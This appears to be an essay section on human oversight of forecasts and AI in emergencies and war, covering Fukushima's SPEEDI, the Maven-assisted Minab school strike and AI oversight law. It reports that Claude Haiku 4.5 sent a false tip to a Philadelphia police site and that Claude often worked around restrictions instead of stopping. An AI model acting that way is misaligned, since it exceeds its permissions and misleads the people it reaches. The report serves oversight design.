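The rule behind the closure ignored most of what the model calculated, so the closure was not really a case of overreliance on a model. The new limit gave the model more influence, which made its errors more important. Volcanologists often estimate the output of ash from the height of the plume. Output rises with roughly the fourth power of height, so a 10 per cent error in height produces an error of almost 50 per cent in the amount of ash. In the made-up cloud, that error would move the 4-milligram line by a little over 100 kilometres,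 whereas under the old rule it would hardly have mattered.

Responsibilities are now fairly clear. The Met Office forecasts the ash, the regulator sets the limits with advice from manufacturers, and an airline that wants to fly through ash has to make the case that it can do so safely. The regulator and the manufacturers worked out the first limit within days, while aircraft were grounded and airlines were losing money, although they could have done it years earlier. An agency that plans to use AI flood forecasts could avoid setting its limits under similar pressure by deciding before an emergency what probability of flooding justifies evacuating a town.

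### The forecasts nobody used at Fukushima

In Japan a year later, the people ordering an evacuation never received the forecast. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and that afternoon the government had SPEEDI, its system for forecasting the spread of radiation, switched to emergency mode. According to Newsday's *Japan ignored its own radiation forecasts*, SPEEDI predicted before a planned release of gas from the plant that the plume would pass directly over Karino Elementary School, a little over six miles away. The reports went no further than the nuclear safety agency. Neither the prime minister, Naoto Kan, nor the local authorities saw them, and the school became a temporary evacuation centre.

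The mayor of Namie told the Associated Press that it took him more than 24 hours to realise, from watching television, that the evacuees were in danger. He sent buses for some of them, but the buses took them to another part of town that was also in the plume's forecast path.

SPEEDI did lack a vital input, the data it normally used on how much radioactive material was escaping. According to an official account published by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, the forecasts instead assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, a minute quantity. They could therefore show where a release would go, but not how large the doses would be. The comparison between places, however, did not depend on the size of the release. If the map showed five times as much radiation at the school as at a shelter further south, the ratio would still be five with a release a billion times larger. The forecasts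 therefore gave enough information to choose between two shelters, but not to decide whether a town had to evacuate.

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, decided in October 2014 to stop using SPEEDI to alert residents to evacuate. Kawada writes in *SPEEDI radiation forecasting dropped by NRA as primary alert system* that it did so because the system had not worked properly in the disaster. The regulator now bases evacuation near the plant on the plant's condition, and evacuation further away on radiation measurements.

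There is a good case for that decision. Nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will leak or how much will escape, and the wind changes. If the wind blows inland for six hours and then out to sea, a forecast that is six hours off on the time of the release could send people from a safe place into the plume. Measurements avoid this error because they don't depend on predicting when the release will happen.

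Measurements show radiation only after it has arrived. Iwasaki (2013) argues that the SPEEDI model had predicted the wind direction reasonably well, and that people from Namie would not have fled along the path of the plume if they had seen its predictions. Specialists at a session described in *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* wanted Japan to use measurements and model predictions together.

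Using both seems better, provided officials do not order or cancel an evacuation on the forecast alone. Once they have decided to move people, they need to choose roads and shelters, and a rough wind forecast is better than none. Part of the failure in 2011 was in delivering the forecasts, and withdrawing them would not fix that. Any future warning from a simulation or an AI could be lost in the same way unless a particular official is responsible for passing it on.

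### Maven and the school at Minab

AI can now produce recommendations far faster than SPEEDI did, and military targeting shows how that affects the person who approves them. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture for American commanders. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike in the same program. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the military added Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024, which allowed commanders to generate lists of targets and rank them.

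The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or one every 86 seconds on average. Over the first 38 days the total passed 13,000, or about one every four minutes. These averages don't prove that anyone skipped a check. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each target on the first day, and staff may well have examined many of the targets before the war began.

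The speed had benefits. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general who said that threat warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts range from 156 to more than 170.

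In early reporting on the deadly school strike in Iran, officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

A Bloomberg investigation in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, attributed a larger role to the software. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Some analysts had noticed the new walls, separate entrances and playground, but the main targeting database still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in EconoTimes'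 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven recommended the site, some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and the specialists in civilian harm, whose team had suffered staff cuts, never assessed it.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the investigators' findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

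These accounts are compatible, because people left a record uncorrected and the software could have processed it as designed and still put a school on a target list. The evidence that officers relied too heavily on the database is strong, because the military already had information that contradicted it. Whether they also relied too heavily on Maven depends on what the program showed them and how long they had to look at it, and the Pentagon has not published either. In July the Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

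Longer reviews alone might not have saved the school. Suppose a database is wrong about 10 targets in 1,000. A reviewer who checks each recommendation against the same database will approve all 10, even with an hour for each. If the reviewer checks recent photographs instead, they might catch eight. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, which would allow the same kind of mistake to continue.

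### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A person approves each strike that Maven recommends, but an AI agent may act before anyone has seen what it is about to do. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in a report on unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

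The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That criticism was fair even though the tip did little harm, because an agent that made the same mistake once a day would have sent about 60 false tips before anyone noticed. In a flood, 60 false calls for rescue could keep crews from people who were drowning.

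Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That works for tests, but an agent that coordinates a real emergency has to contact the outside world. It could label every message as written by an AI system and include the phone number of a person on duty, so that anyone who received a strange message could report it within minutes.

### What the law asks of human overseers

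The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. High-risk uses include dispatching emergency services and helping to run electricity and water supplies. Military systems are exempt, and a chatbot that drafts options for a minister would often fall outside the high-risk category.

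The Act, passed in 2024, was originally due to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency dispatch. An agency that buys a dispatch system now should therefore require a stop function in the contract rather than assume the vendor has built one.

A memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 covers "high-impact" uses of AI by civilian agencies. It requires testing before use, continued monitoring, trained operators and human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using systems that don't meet the requirements, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so neither set of rules would have applied to Maven.

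Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that such duties protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally rely on people to catch errors that the evidence suggests people are bad at catching. The policies may do harm, because a government can cite human oversight to defend a faulty system, and vendors and agencies can blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that its overseers can do what the plan expects of them. The public could then review the evidence and approve or reject the system.

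Minab illustrates the danger. Defenders of the system point out that a human approved the target, but that is little evidence that the approval was a serious check. Green's argument is weaker as a reason to drop oversight duties altogether. People do catch some errors, particularly on subjects they know well, and a legal right to halt a system is useful even to an overseer who misses most mistakes. Agencies can also meet his demand for evidence in an emergency if they gather the evidence beforehand. For a system they need at once, they could allow a trial of a few weeks that ends automatically unless the evidence supports continuing.

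On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The promise of control will mean little unless control is defined, since a targeting system in which an officer clicks to approve each strike could satisfy it. The proposal on disclosing incidents could achieve more if it set a deadline, such as requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them. But part of the delay in Philadelphia came from not noticing the incident, so the rule would also need to make companies look for incidents.

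### Measures an agency could adopt

Spending and action limits are the easiest safeguard to test. The most that an agent can do wrong is roughly

rate the limit allows × time until somebody notices

If an agent can commit £10,000 an hour and a manager checks every eight hours, the agent can waste up to £80,000 between checks. Halving the limit or checking twice as often would halve the possible loss. The limit should sit in separate software that the agent cannot change, because the AI model Claude often worked around restrictions. It should also be tighter for actions that nobody can undo. An agent helping with a flood might reserve pumps freely but need approval before telling a town to evacuate. An earthquake warning has to go out within seconds, which leaves no time for approval, so officials have to approve the conditions for sending it beforehand and accept that some warnings will be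 wrong.

The time available for each review depends on staffing. Six reviewers who need ten minutes for each recommendation can handle 36 an hour. If the system produces 60, the backlog grows by 24 an hour, and reviewers are likely to start spending six minutes on each instead of ten. An agency should decide in advance whether to slow the system down or have staff handle the most urgent cases and leave the rest. Either choice may delay help for people who are waiting for it. Reviewers also need a source of information that the system did not use, such as a phone call to somebody at the scene.

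Logs should record the model version, the information it received, its advice, and who accepted or rejected that advice, how quickly and why. The official inquiry into the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic could not find out who had decided to extend the cull, which a log would have shown. Logs prevent mistakes only if somebody reads them. If staff check a random 5 per cent of an agent's actions, they have only a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten bad ones. With 60 bad ones, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. Random checks therefore suit frequent, minor errors, but somebody should review every action that could kill someone.

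Staff can stop a system only if they can manage without it. They may have to, as the American military did when it barred Anthropic from its work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance and had to bring in other companies. One useful drill is to switch the system off without notice in the middle of an exercise. Staff then have to find out which alerts have already gone out and which pumps are on the road, because stopping an agent halfway can leave a town with a warning and no shelter. Drills take time from other work, but one a year may not be enough, because people lose skills they seldom use. Drills would also show whether a warning reaches the person who needs it, which did not happen at Fukushima.

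A named person should answer for each important decision, but blaming that person can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a worker who takes the blame for a machine he or she barely controlled. An officer with a few minutes to decide and an old database could easily become one. The person who approves a recommendation should answer for that choice only if he or she had the time, information and authority to refuse it. A more senior official should answer for the conditions, including how fast the system runs, how old its data are and whether anyone has tested the reviewers. A minister who makes the final decision should explain in public which harms he or she chose to accept, rather than say only that the AI recommended it or that he or she followed the science.
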